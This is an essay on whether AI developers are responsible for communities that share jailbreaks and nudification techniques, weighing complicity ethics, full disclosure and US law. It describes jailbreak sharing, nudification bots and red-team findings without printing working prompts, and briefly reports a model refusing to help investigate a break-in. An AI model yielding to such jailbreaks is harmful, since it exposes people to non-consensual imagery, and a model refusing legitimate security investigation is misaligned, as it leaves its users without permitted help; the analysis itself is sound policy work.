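# Should AI developers be responsible for user communities that share misuse techniques?

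## The communities, and what responsibility could mean

Some users of AI systems share tips for getting a system to do what its developer forbids. This had begun by December 2022, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. It now happens on AI companies' own chat servers, on websites that list prompts, on Reddit, and in private groups. Many of the people involved are curious or annoyed, but some want sexual pictures of a classmate. A developer's responsibility for this sharing depends a good deal on where it happens and on what kind of obligation is meant.

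### Safeguards, jailbreaks and other misuse techniques

A developer is a company that builds an AI model and offers it to users. A safeguard is anything that stops the model from giving forbidden help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes several kinds. Some are built into the model, which the developer trains on sample attacks until it refuses them. Others work outside the model. Filters check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, and monitors look through a user's requests for signs of malice so that the developer can cut that user off. No single safeguard is reliable, and preventing some harms may take several at once.

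A "misuse technique" is any prompt, setting, add-on or tool, passed between users, that gets an AI system to do what its developer forbids. One example is a jailbreak, a request worded to get past the safeguards so that the model answers a question it would refuse if asked plainly. Another is a ready-made bot for nudification, which means using AI to make a sexual or undressed image of a real person without consent. The bot's customer uploads a photograph and doesn't need to learn any special wording.

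### Why people share them

The best figures on motive cover people who try to get round a refusal, a much larger group than those who post techniques. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly in the summer of 2024. Over a quarter had tried to extract an answer that the chatbot first refused. Their reasons included testing the limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and wanting a particular piece of information (120), and some gave more than one. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another was sure that the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Because the survey's loose definition includes anybody who pressed on after a refusal, it is decent evidence that ordinary curiosity and irritation account for much of the demand, but it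 is less useful for learning who supplies the techniques.

Evidence about the people who supply jailbreaks comes mostly from interviews and inference. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, interviewed Alex Albert, a computer science student who founded the website Jailbreak Chat and compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a game. Visitors to the site could upload their own jailbreaks and vote on other people's. The site put the prompts with the most net votes at the top, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of how jailbreaks change, so at least some contributors probably cared about their ranking.

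Research is a motive too, and developers have encouraged it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company wanted people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did. The spokesperson added that users who kept breaking the rules could be warned, suspended or banned.

Money is another motive. Tom Jarvis, an investigator at the Centre for Information Resilience, spent two weeks in June 2026 reviewing nudification bots on the messaging app Telegram. In *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, he explains that the bots sell credits for images, and that many give free credits to users who bring in others by sharing a link. Elsewhere on Telegram, the abuse itself is the reward. *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, a Pixel Envy blog post, discusses a group whose members look for ways around the safeguards of image generators, mostly to harass women. The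 journalist Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media has followed the group for a couple of years.

Posts rarely contain reliable evidence of why someone wrote them, and a technique works equally well whatever the motive was. If someone posts a technique for fun, a reader can still use it for abuse.

### Four kinds of place

Three powers matter in any community where users share techniques: seeing a post, deleting it, and banning its author from the model. The developer has all three in a community it runs, but has progressively less power in communities less closely connected to it.

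| Kind of place | Example | Who can see a post | Who can delete it | Who can ban the author from the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official community | OpenAI's server on the chat service Discord | Members, who must link an OpenAI account | OpenAI's moderators, or Discord | OpenAI, which holds the linked account |
| Marketplace | FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website | Any visitor, though a paid listing may hide the text | The marketplace | The developer, if it can work out which account is the author's |
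| Independent community | The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak | Any visitor | The forum's volunteer moderators, or Reddit | The developer, on the same condition |
| Closed or paid group | BreakGPT, an invitation-only Discord server | Members | The group's administrators, or the chat service | The developer, if it learns of the post at all |

Developers usually run even their official communities on another company's platform. Discord hosts OpenAI's server, and it expects the owners and moderators of public servers to handle reports themselves and escalate the serious ones. OpenAI's server is distinguished by its entry requirement. Its verification page says that people must show they have an active OpenAI account and link it to their Discord account before joining. OpenAI could use that link to trace an offending post directly to the poster's OpenAI account.

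That step is missing on a marketplace. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected prompts that users had tagged as jailbreaks on FlowGPT, and reported their findings to both OpenAI and FlowGPT. OpenAI could change ChatGPT in response, but only FlowGPT could take the prompts down. Marketplaces still come above Reddit in the ordering because some of them presumably need the developer's model to run what they sell, so the developer can make demands of them as their supplier.

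Reddit itself closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025, when the community had over 229,000 users (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

Communities can be closed to different degrees. Shen and colleagues found BreakGPT through a public directory of Discord servers and then joined. Charging money doesn't make a group secret either. Operators of the bots that Jarvis reviewed advertise them in public posts to attract customers.

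xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fits the scheme badly because its image generator, Grok, answers requests on Musk's social network X. For xAI, X is therefore both a general platform and something close to an official community. X's terms of service have forbidden jailbreaking since January 2026, and users who break the rule can lose their accounts.

### Liability, responsibility and policy

Calling a developer "responsible" can be a legal or a moral claim. Legal liability means that a court or regulator can make the company pay or change what it does. It depends on the country, and often on what the company knew. Moral responsibility means that the company deserves blame, or ought to prevent or repair a harm, whatever the law requires.

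The dispute over that Telegram group is about moral responsibility. Maiberg wrote that sexual images of real people without their consent are "the cost of doing business with AI image generators", while acknowledging that some companies prevent more of them than others. Pixel Envy objected to the phrase, arguing that a developer chooses how open-ended its product is, and therefore how much room users have to hunt for weak points. Even if both are right about the facts, a court might not find xAI liable.

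A third kind of responsibility comes from self-imposed policy, the rules that a company writes for itself or its users and can rewrite when it likes. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), for instance, warn users that they may lose access if they circumvent the company's safeguards. But the policies do not commit OpenAI to acting in any particular case, so someone whose photograph a user has altered cannot tell from reading the policies what OpenAI will do for them.

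### Five duties

People who call for developers to "take responsibility" for these communities could be asking for any of five things, which differ in cost and in whom they burden.

1. Moderate its own spaces. The developer removes techniques from the forums, servers and stores that it runs, and removes members who keep posting them.

2. Watch other people's spaces. Staff or contractors read the marketplaces and subreddits where techniques appear. Shen and colleagues did this from outside with a small academic team, so the public part is feasible. Closed groups would require somebody to join under a pretext or to rely on informants.

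3. Fix the system when a technique appears. The developer reproduces the technique and changes the model or its filters. To train a model against an attack, a developer needs examples of it, as Bengio and colleagues point out, which makes a public post a leak and a bug report at once. Fixes tend not to last. In June 2026 the British security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and violent images; OpenAI added safeguards, and the researchers then found other ways round, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), which summarises a BBC investigation. That does not make the effort futile. When the research group FAR.AI tried widely available jailbreaks for weapons and hacking requests on leading models, some systems resisted the kinds it tested and others had numerous weaknesses, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) records. A gap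 like that suggests that how well safeguards hold is partly the developer's own doing.

4. Act against offending accounts and sellers. The developer suspends people who use or sell techniques, and cuts off businesses that resell its model for forbidden purposes. Jarvis thinks that some Telegram bots merely collect payment and forward each request to a larger service, in which case one decision by that service could disable several bots. The cost is error. Bengio and colleagues note that enforcement of this kind can hinder useful safety research by accident, and OpenAI's *Usage Policies* offer an appeal to users who think the company has made a mistake.

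5. Keep a channel open for researchers. The developer gives people who find a technique somewhere to report it, and some assurance that reporting will not get them banned. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2023 that the company was considering a bounty programme, under which it would pay people for reporting weak spots.

These duties can conflict. A moderator who deletes a post on sight fulfills the first duty but may discard what engineers need for the third. A strict version of the fourth drives away the people the fifth is meant to attract.

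### One technique in four places

Suppose a developer offers an image model that edits photographs users upload. The model runs on the developer's own computers, and the rules forbid nudification. A user finds a prompt that, on most attempts, gets the model to undress the person in a photograph, and posts it in four places, one after another.

The first is the developer's Discord server, which requires a linked account. Once a moderator reads the post, the developer knows its exact wording, when it was posted, and which customer wrote it. The developer can delete the post, expel the author from the server, and suspend the author's access to the model. It can also test the wording, block it, and search its records of past requests (if it keeps them) to see who else has used it. It cannot recall copies that members made before the deletion.

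Next the user offers the wording for sale on a marketplace. The developer can see the listing's title, seller name and price, but perhaps not the wording itself unless it buys a copy or the marketplace provides one. It can ask the marketplace to remove the listing. To suspend the seller, it first has to find the matching customer account, perhaps by looking for whoever used the wording earliest.

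The third place is a subreddit. The whole text is public, so the developer can read it for free the day it is posted, provided that someone is looking or someone tells the developer. The developer knows only the author's Reddit username. It can report the post to the subreddit's moderators and to Reddit, and wait for them to act. Meanwhile, it can test the wording and block it, as in the first case.

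The last case is a post in a private Telegram group. The developer cannot delete the post, and will not know it exists unless a member, a journalist or a researcher passes it on. But when members try the wording, their requests and photographs still go to the developer's computers, where a filter or monitor may catch them even if the developer has never seen the post. If the members use a bot that resells the model, all their requests arrive under the bot operator's account and look to the developer like heavy use by a single customer.

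The person in the photograph is unlikely to be in any of the four communities, or to hear of the post before the picture reaches someone they know.

The example depends on the model running on the developer's computers. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. If this developer had done so, it would never receive the requests, it would have no account to suspend, and a fix would protect only users who chose to install it.

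## The moral arguments for and against

When a user makes a fake nude from a stranger's photograph with a prompt someone else posted, the user does the main wrong, and whoever posted the prompt helped. The developer supplied the model and, if the prompt was shared on the developer's own Discord server, the place where the poster and the user met. Philosophers who write about complicity have worked out how to grade such secondary involvement.

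### Hosting, tolerating, encouraging and taking part

The fullest scheme comes from *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. It defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, and each bears full responsibility for it. A person whose involvement had no causal effect is less than complicit, which may cover some cases of deliberately looking away.

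A developer would be taking part in the abuse if its own staff wrote prompts for undressing people, and encouraging it if its moderators praised or rewarded such prompts. Inviting people to test a filter, as OpenAI has done, is different, because the company doesn't share the aims of a member who uses the result against a classmate. A developer merely hosts a post if it runs the server, but tolerates the post if a moderator reads it and leaves it up. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the pair's work, explains that tolerance can become complicity if wrongdoers learn that nobody will report them and carry on for that reason, because the silence has then contributed to the wrongdoing.

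The summary also gives a formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, knew about the contribution and knew that the act was wrong. Badness means how bad the main wrong is. Contribution covers, among other things, how essential the help was, how close it was to the harm and whether anyone could undo it. None of these has units, but the structure still implies that a developer that hates nudification, and so has no shared purpose, can deserve blame through the first term. It also implies that a developer that acted under compulsion deserves no blame.

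Mellema (2016) holds in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* that it is always blameworthy to do something that makes one an accomplice. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, accept that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do if a greater good requires it. Their view suits a help forum better, because a server that answers thousands of ordinary questions may be worth running even though some abusive posts will get through.

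### Five arguments for responsibility

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | A company runs a space where it can foresee that some users will commit wrongs. It can make those wrongs less likely at reasonable cost. | It must take reasonable steps to do so. |
| Benefit | A developer gains money or publicity from misuse. Victims bear the cost. | It must give up the gain, or spend it on prevention and repair. |
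| Knowledge | A developer knows of a particular technique that endangers people. It can reduce the danger at reasonable cost. | It must act on what it knows. |
| Risk creation | By offering a model, a developer exposes strangers to a risk that they did not choose and do not impose in return. | It must guard against that risk and answer for the harm. |
| Cheapest avoider | Precautions cost society least when the duty falls on whoever can take them most cheaply. The developer is that party. | The duty should fall on the developer. |

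In *The Ethics of Social Media*, Howard (2024) applies the control argument to social media companies. In one example, a parking garage owner refuses to install proper lighting. Nobody can demand that the owner prevent all crime, because the garage would have to close and the public would lose it. But an owner who takes no reasonable steps is complicit in the crimes that follow. Howard concludes that platforms must look for wrongful posts instead of waiting for complaints, and that they have a stronger duty when their own ranking systems show those posts to more people.

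The developer controls its Discord server much like an owner controls a garage, which supports moderating it. The developer has a heavier duty for an in-product store that puts popular items at the top than for a chat channel that shows posts in order of arrival. The subreddit belongs to Reddit and its volunteers, so the argument gives the developer no duty to patrol it. However, a developer that serves its model from its own computers also controls the service on which users make the pictures, which Howard does not discuss. Users have to enter the wording into that service, wherever they found it. If owning a garage creates a duty to light it, running the service presumably creates a duty to filter requests and suspend abusive accounts.

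The benefit argument is similar to the legal doctrine of unjust enrichment, under which courts can take away profits made unjustly at other people's expense. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals to use the doctrine against AI companies. It fits communities poorly, because a free Discord server earns nothing directly and much of the publicity from a famous jailbreak is unwelcome. The money is easiest to see in the Telegram case, where a bot operator pays the developer for the model he resells. That supports cutting off such sellers, and perhaps compensating victims, which goes beyond the five duties. Howard uses profit more modestly, as a sign that a company can afford precautions. This use seems sounder, because if a developer's obligations depended on its profit, one that lost money on every image would owe its victims less.

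Knowledge supports a different set of duties. Howard starts from the duty to save a drowning child when the burden is reasonable, and infers that a platform must remove dangerous posts once it learns of them. That duty would not require anyone to hire a network of lifeguards, so it doesn't require a platform to search for such posts. An AI developer can also use knowledge from spaces it doesn't control. If a journalist passes on the wording from the private Telegram group, the developer can block that wording even though it can't remove the post. Knowledge is therefore the most direct argument for fixing the system when a technique appears, and a good reason to keep a channel open for people who report techniques.

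A company could avoid responsibility under the knowledge argument by never looking for misuse. Howard's account of complicity prevents most of this, because it also covers what a company should have known. A developer of an image editor should know by now that some users will try to undress people in photos, though it can't be expected to predict the wording of a particular prompt. A developer may also have known more than it admits. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis of crimes that people commit through AI agents, points out that internal tests and audits could serve as evidence that a developer knew of some of these crimes.

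For the risk-creation argument, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on Fletcher's idea of non-reciprocal risk, which holds that people should answer for harm, even if they were careful, when they impose far more risk on the victim than the victim's own activities create. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, whereas the person in the photograph endangers nobody. The argument applies wherever the wording appeared, because the risk comes from the model.

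If creating risk were always enough for blame, though, almost everybody would be to blame. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, discuss Floridi's proposal that everyone who causally contributes to a bad outcome should, by default, bear full responsibility for it, whatever they intended. Howard rejects rules that broad because they would make a taxi driver an accomplice if a passenger later killed someone in a bar fight. Happe and colleagues add that blame ordinarily requires the ability to foresee the harm and the power to prevent it. They imagine a toolmaker who builds in the best safeguards available, but somebody then swaps in a stronger AI model that gets round them in a way nobody could have anticipated. The toolmaker is hard to blame for the result, despite having helped cause it.

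Nudification is an easier case, because developers can foresee this kind of misuse, even if not the exact wording of requests. The argument from risk creation therefore supports a demanding duty to fix the system. Developers should prepare before any community posts a technique, for instance by checking finished images as well as requests.

The cheapest-avoider argument goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). As *AI and the law* (2024) explains, placing liability on the party that can avoid an accident at the lowest cost, regardless of blame, gives society its precautions as cheaply as possible. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus among scholars, with a range of caveats, that developers can avoid accidents at lower cost than users. Sharkey (2022), in *Products Liability in the Digital Age*, examines the same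 reasoning as a ground for holding online stores liable for what other firms sell through them. ITIF (2021), a US technology think tank, objected that online marketplaces can do little to keep defective products out. This objection is more convincing for physical goods than for prompts, which a marketplace can read before listing them.

The cheapest avoider depends on the precaution. Whoever runs the space can most easily delete the post, whether that is the developer on its own server, the marketplace, or the subreddit's moderators. Only the developer can block the wording, in all four cases. The argument thus strongly favours fixing the model and suspending accounts. It favours watching other people's spaces only if reading public posts is an easy way to find out what needs fixing, as it seems to have been for Shen and colleagues.

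### The later wrongdoer's choice

After the developer released the model, one person freely chose to post the prompt and another freely chose to use it, so perhaps they alone are responsible for the harm. Happe and colleagues discuss a rule of this sort, borrowed from the law on principals and agents, under which a person who delegates a task to an AI system stays responsible for its foreseeable actions. That rule stops users from shifting all the blame onto the developer, but it doesn't clear the developer, because one party's blame need not reduce another's. Howard argues that a gunman is responsible for a shooting, but the gun manufacturer may still be an accomplice if it neglected reasonable steps such as making bullets traceable.

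A user's choice to jailbreak a model cannot by itself excuse a carelessly weak safeguard, because the safeguard exists to stop people who choose to misuse the model. *Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for tracing fault in AI cases, takes a middle position in which a user's intervening acts can limit a developer's responsibility, but manufacturers must still design against misuse they can reasonably foresee.

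The objection is stronger when misuse takes effort. Somebody who spends weeks defeating a good filter contributes much more to the misuse than somebody who pastes in a sentence. Sharing a technique removes that effort for everyone after the first person, which gives developers a reason to care about the communities as well as the people who invent the techniques.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would go furthest to protect developers, by shielding them from lawsuits over harm caused by customers' misuse. To qualify, a developer would have to satisfy a government-authorised private body that it met a heightened standard of care. Ball's list of desirable safeguards includes resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests. So even under this proposal, a developer would be shielded from liability for a customer's choices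 only if it had taken precautions of its own.

### Companies policing talk about their own products

A developer that deletes a post about a broken safeguard protects both people whose photographs could be misused and its own reputation, so outsiders can't easily tell which it meant to protect.

The philosopher Matthew Kramer presses a more general charge of private censorship. He argues that the big social networks have become public forums, so their owners must respect free expression much as a state must. Howard replies that networks already remove spam and lawful pornography without wronging anybody, and that they cannot imprison people for their views. A company's chat server is even less like a public forum than Facebook. But these replies do not address the developer's conflict of interest. Unlike Facebook, which has no special stake in most of the posts it removes, a developer has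 an obvious stake in whether people hear that its filter failed.

The objection to restricting speech is weakest on the developer's official server, because members can say the same thing elsewhere. It is stronger if the developer presses Reddit or a marketplace to take posts down, or suspends customers for discussing a technique they haven't used against anyone. On its own server, the developer could meet most of the objection by removing the working prompt but leaving up the statement that the filter fails. That statement would also warn customers and people who fear becoming targets.

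### The full-disclosure dispute

People in computer security have argued over much the same question for decades. "Full disclosure" means publishing the details of a security flaw for everyone. Johnson (2017), in *Exposing the Fallacies of Security by Obscurity*, traces the idea to around 1853, when it applied to weaknesses in safes and locks. The dispute over software flaws peaked in 2001.

In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) argued against publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting software flaws. Culp managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, and five computer worms had done billions of dollars of damage that year. Each used a flaw for which somebody had already published such instructions, and some copied the published code and file names. Culp denied that the details helped defenders, because administrators could install a fix without understanding the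 flaw. Culp also argued that publicity had not made administrators hurry, since vendors had released some of the fixes as much as a year before the worms spread.

Levy (2001) disputed part of the evidence. The Code Red worm exploited a flaw that the security firm eEye had announced, but it used a different and more sophisticated method than the one eEye had described, so there was no sign that eEye's details helped the attacker. The announcement might have prompted the attack, but Microsoft's own advisory was just as likely to have done so.

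Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, argued that only publicity got software flaws fixed. When researchers reported flaws quietly, vendors had little reason to act, and many flaws stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish. Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre. Schneier answered that the fire was real because programmers had created the flaws, and that blaming whoever pointed them out would not remove them. His argument supports the objection that a developer should repair its system instead of silencing the people who show that it fails. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, likewise want the law to steer AI companies toward technical safety measures, and they oppose both broad immunity and broad liability.

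The two sides were closer than they sounded. Schneier wanted vendors to get a few weeks' warning and agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible, possibly criminal. Many researchers later settled on reporting vulnerabilities privately before publishing them. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier accepts that compromise but thinks it works only as long as vendors know that full publication is the alternative.

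Schneier's concession matters a great deal for jailbreaks. With software, describing a flaw is usually a separate step from writing a tool that anyone can use to exploit it, and Schneier thinks the danger rises by orders of magnitude once the tool exists. A jailbreak prompt reveals the flaw and also lets anyone who can copy and paste exploit it. The case for full disclosure therefore does little to justify posting a working nudification prompt on Reddit, though it does justify announcing that the filter fails and sending the wording to the developer. If the developer then calls the problem theoretical, as software vendors used to, the person who found it can show the wording to an independent tester before making it public.

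### Models on the developer's machines, and released weights

The worms Culp described spread because a fix had to reach a huge number of computers whose owners were slow to install it. When a model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can apply a fix without waiting for users to install it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists conditions under which publishing dangerous knowledge helps defenders more than attackers, including that an effective fix exists and that someone can impose it centrally, as with a change to a website.

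A developer's duty to fix a vulnerability is much stronger when it can protect everyone at once with a central fix. Central fixing also weakens the argument for posting techniques publicly, since there aren't many separate administrators to warn. The remaining reasons to post are to put pressure on the developer and to let other developers learn from the technique.

The other condition, that an effective fix exists, is less likely to hold. Ball expects that problems such as robustness against attack will never be perfectly solved and that developers will handle them piecemeal. Blocking one wording of a prompt leaves its variants usable. If so, "fix it, don't silence people" is a false choice, because deleting the working prompt from the official server at least slows its spread while engineers work on a fix.

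These arguments apply differently when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that let anyone with suitable hardware run the model. Ball notes that release takes requests and fixes out of the developer's control and also lets people remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. The developer is then no longer the cheapest avoider of most misuse, and watching the communities mainly helps it learn what to change in the next version. However, the risk-creation argument gets stronger, because the developer chose a step that it cannot reverse, and Lepora and Goodin count reversibility when they grade a contribution. The duty to fix therefore applies mostly before release, when the developer decides what the model can do and whether to publish it.

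Keeping the weights private also has drawbacks. Happe and colleagues report that an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's preferred model, Anthropic's Opus, refused to help investigate because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the company used a model with open weights instead. In 2025 Ball judged that the benefits of open frontier models probably still outweighed the added risk, but warned that this could change.

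### Two missing quantities

Howard asks companies to take "reasonable steps", and Calabresi's test compares the costs of precautions. Neither gives a definite answer unless we know how much harm a shared technique adds and how much of that harm moderation prevents.

Suppose 50 readers of the subreddit post would use its wording to undress someone in an image. If 45 of them would otherwise have found another method that week, the post added five abusers and deleting it could stop five at most, so the developer's money is probably better spent on filters. If only five would have found another method, the post added 45, and a fast report to Reddit could matter a lot if Reddit acts before most of them have copied the text. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to make the most difference to people who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it. Nearly everyone who wants a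 copy-and-paste prompt could fit that description, unless equally good prompts are easy to find elsewhere.

The same uncertainty affects the case against moderation, since Schneier's claim that disclosure helps more than it hurts is also about net effects. Levy could test Culp's account of Code Red by comparing the worm with the published description, but a nudified picture doesn't show which post, if any, taught its maker what wording to use in a prompt. The closest evidence is the developer's own log of requests.

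## What United States law requires

No federal statute requires a developer to police the places where people trade misuse techniques, and most of the relevant law limits liability instead of imposing duties. When a victim sues a company over something its users did, judges mostly look at who created the unlawful material and what the company intended. On both points, a developer faces much less legal risk from the prompts that users post than from the images its model makes. American courts do not try to estimate how much extra abuse a shared prompt causes.

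### Users' posts under Section 230

The United States has a broad hosting exemption, a rule that protects operators of online services from liability for users' posts. Congress passed it in 1996, partly to undo a New York ruling against Prodigy, a company with online message boards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*, Prodigy screened posts with software and had "Board Leaders" remove those that broke its guidelines. The court treated this editorial control as a reason to hold Prodigy liable for a user's allegedly defamatory post, so a company that never moderated would have been safer.

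The exemption is Section 230 of the Communications Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), a briefing for Congress, breaks its main protection into three conditions:

1. The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which means nearly anything that gives several people access to a server.
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the material. Courts usually read this as barring suits over an editor's ordinary decisions, such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter something.
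3. Somebody else provided the material.

A developer's official community probably meets all of them. If the forum is on the developer's website, the developer provides the service. If it is a Discord server, Discord provides the service, but the developer is at least a user of it, and Section 230 protects users too. If the person in the photograph sued the developer for leaving the nudification prompt on its server, a court would probably dismiss the claim because it concerns a decision not to withdraw a member's post. The result could be the same even if the person had complained to the developer first. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), a federal appeals court found it irrelevant that a gossip website had refused the victim's request to remove the posts (Goldman, 2014, *Want To Encourage Gossipy Content Online?*).

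A separate clause protects hosts that remove "objectionable" material in good faith. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have refused to find good faith where a company removed material for anticompetitive or pretextual reasons. This clause might not protect a developer that deleted every mention of a broken filter to avoid embarrassment but called the deletions a safety measure. The developer could still rely on the main protection, because removing a post, like publishing one, is an editorial decision.

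Section 230 has five exceptions. It doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions, intellectual property claims, state laws consistent with it, claims under communications privacy law, or certain sex trafficking claims. The intellectual property exception matters for jailbreaks that get a model to reproduce song lyrics or film characters. Because of the criminal exception, a developer whose staff knowingly helped community members distribute child abuse images could not use Section 230 as a defense to a federal charge.

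Section 230's protection has recently become more expensive to use. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that a company that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case cannot immediately appeal. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will have to fight long and costly lawsuits. Trial judges can still dismiss weak claims at the start, so the ruling hurts companies most where the law is unclear, which includes nearly everything about AI.

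### The model's own output

Section 230 doesn't protect a company for material it helped to create or develop. Many courts apply a "material contribution" test, under which a site helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". Merely displaying the content isn't enough. internetcases' *Sixth Circuit holds thedirty.com entitled to Section 230 immunity* quotes the test's wording from an earlier case about Roommates.com.

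The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes two cases that show the limits of Section 230 protection. Section 230 protected Roommates.com for what users typed in a blank box about the roommate they wanted, but not for its search and email systems, which the company had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. Accusearch lost its protection because it had paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records, which it then sold. By analogy, a marketplace with a general upload form is probably protected, but one that pays contributors for working nudification prompts is at much greater risk of losing protection.

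The law on ranking content is less settled. Most courts protect platforms whose algorithms treat harmful posts like any others, but a federal appeals court held in 2024, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech. A developer whose in-product store promotes custom chatbots is therefore somewhat less certain of protection than one whose chat server shows messages in the order they were posted.

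In the case of the edited photograph, the user supplied an ordinary picture and a line of text, neither of which contains a nude body. The model produced the part that makes the image unlawful. Under the test, that seems to be as material a contribution as the developer's system could make.

A March 2026 ruling supports this reading. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued over fraudulent Facebook advertisements, alleging that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text from scammers' suggestions. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, the same judge dismissed claims that Meta's algorithms had spread scam advertisements, because the scammers alone had made the false statements. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, says *Bouck* may mean that Section 230 does not cover newly generated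 output, though it might cover a word-for-word copy of a user's material.

Developers can argue that Section 230 protects them. The Congressional Research Service describes a commentator's view that ChatGPT invents nothing without a prompt and only rearranges other people's material, much as a search engine does. The comparison is more plausible for a chatbot that quotes a web page than for an image model that draws a body. Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks it gives no defence for content that ChatGPT creates, and that Character.AI did not raise it in a lawsuit over its chatbot. By July 2026 courts were growing more reluctant to apply the protection early in AI cases, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). The pending suits against xAI could further test whether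 Section 230 applies, as Miller (2026) notes in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*.

Jailbreaks complicate this because the user worked to get the forbidden result. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, argues that Section 230 does not cover chatbots because developers shape what they produce. But she told Reason, in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, that it is "hard to justify" holding a company liable when a user deliberately defeats its reasonable safeguards. She wants a new immunity written for AI. No court has to follow her view of what the law should be, but courts could reach a similar result under ordinary negligence law by considering whether the developer took reasonable care.

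Miers's argument protects a developer best against new techniques, and less as a technique is shared and becomes common knowledge. If an expert's wording sits on the developer's own forum for a month and still works, the developer has had a month to block it, and its safeguards look less reasonable than on the day the expert got past them.

A company that loses Section 230 protection can still win the case. The *Bouck* investors overcame Section 230 in March but lost in June because federal securities law barred their state claims. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and worked hard to reduce them, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A warning that pictures may be inaccurate would do little for someone whom a user has digitally undressed, but evidence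 that the developer worked to prevent such pictures could still help its defense.

### Helping someone else break the law

Where Section 230 doesn't apply, one option for a victim is to sue under secondary liability, which holds a party liable for a wrong that someone else committed. The Supreme Court has narrowed secondary liability in a series of cases, none of which involved AI.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) is the main case on inducement, which means actively encouraging others to break the law. Two companies distributed free file-sharing software that people used to copy music and films. The Court held that a distributor who takes active steps to encourage infringement, such as advertising an infringing use or teaching people how to do it, can be liable for users' infringement. The companies had courted users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service notorious for piracy. They had also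 declined to filter out infringing files, and they earned more when people used the software more. The Court noted that failing to filter would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned aiding and abetting. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for hosting and recommending the group's posts. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It held that an aider must "consciously and culpably" take part in the wrong so as to help it succeed, and these companies had given the group's accounts no special treatment. The Court left open liability in other cases, such as when a supplier provides a routine service in an unusual way. Its example was a drug company in a 1943 case that mailed a small-town doctor far more morphine than a legitimate practice could use.

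In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a company is liable when it knows its customers are infringing copyright but does not encourage them. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music companies sent it 163,148 notices that particular connections had carried pirated music. Cox warned and suspended subscribers but cut off only 32 for infringement, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

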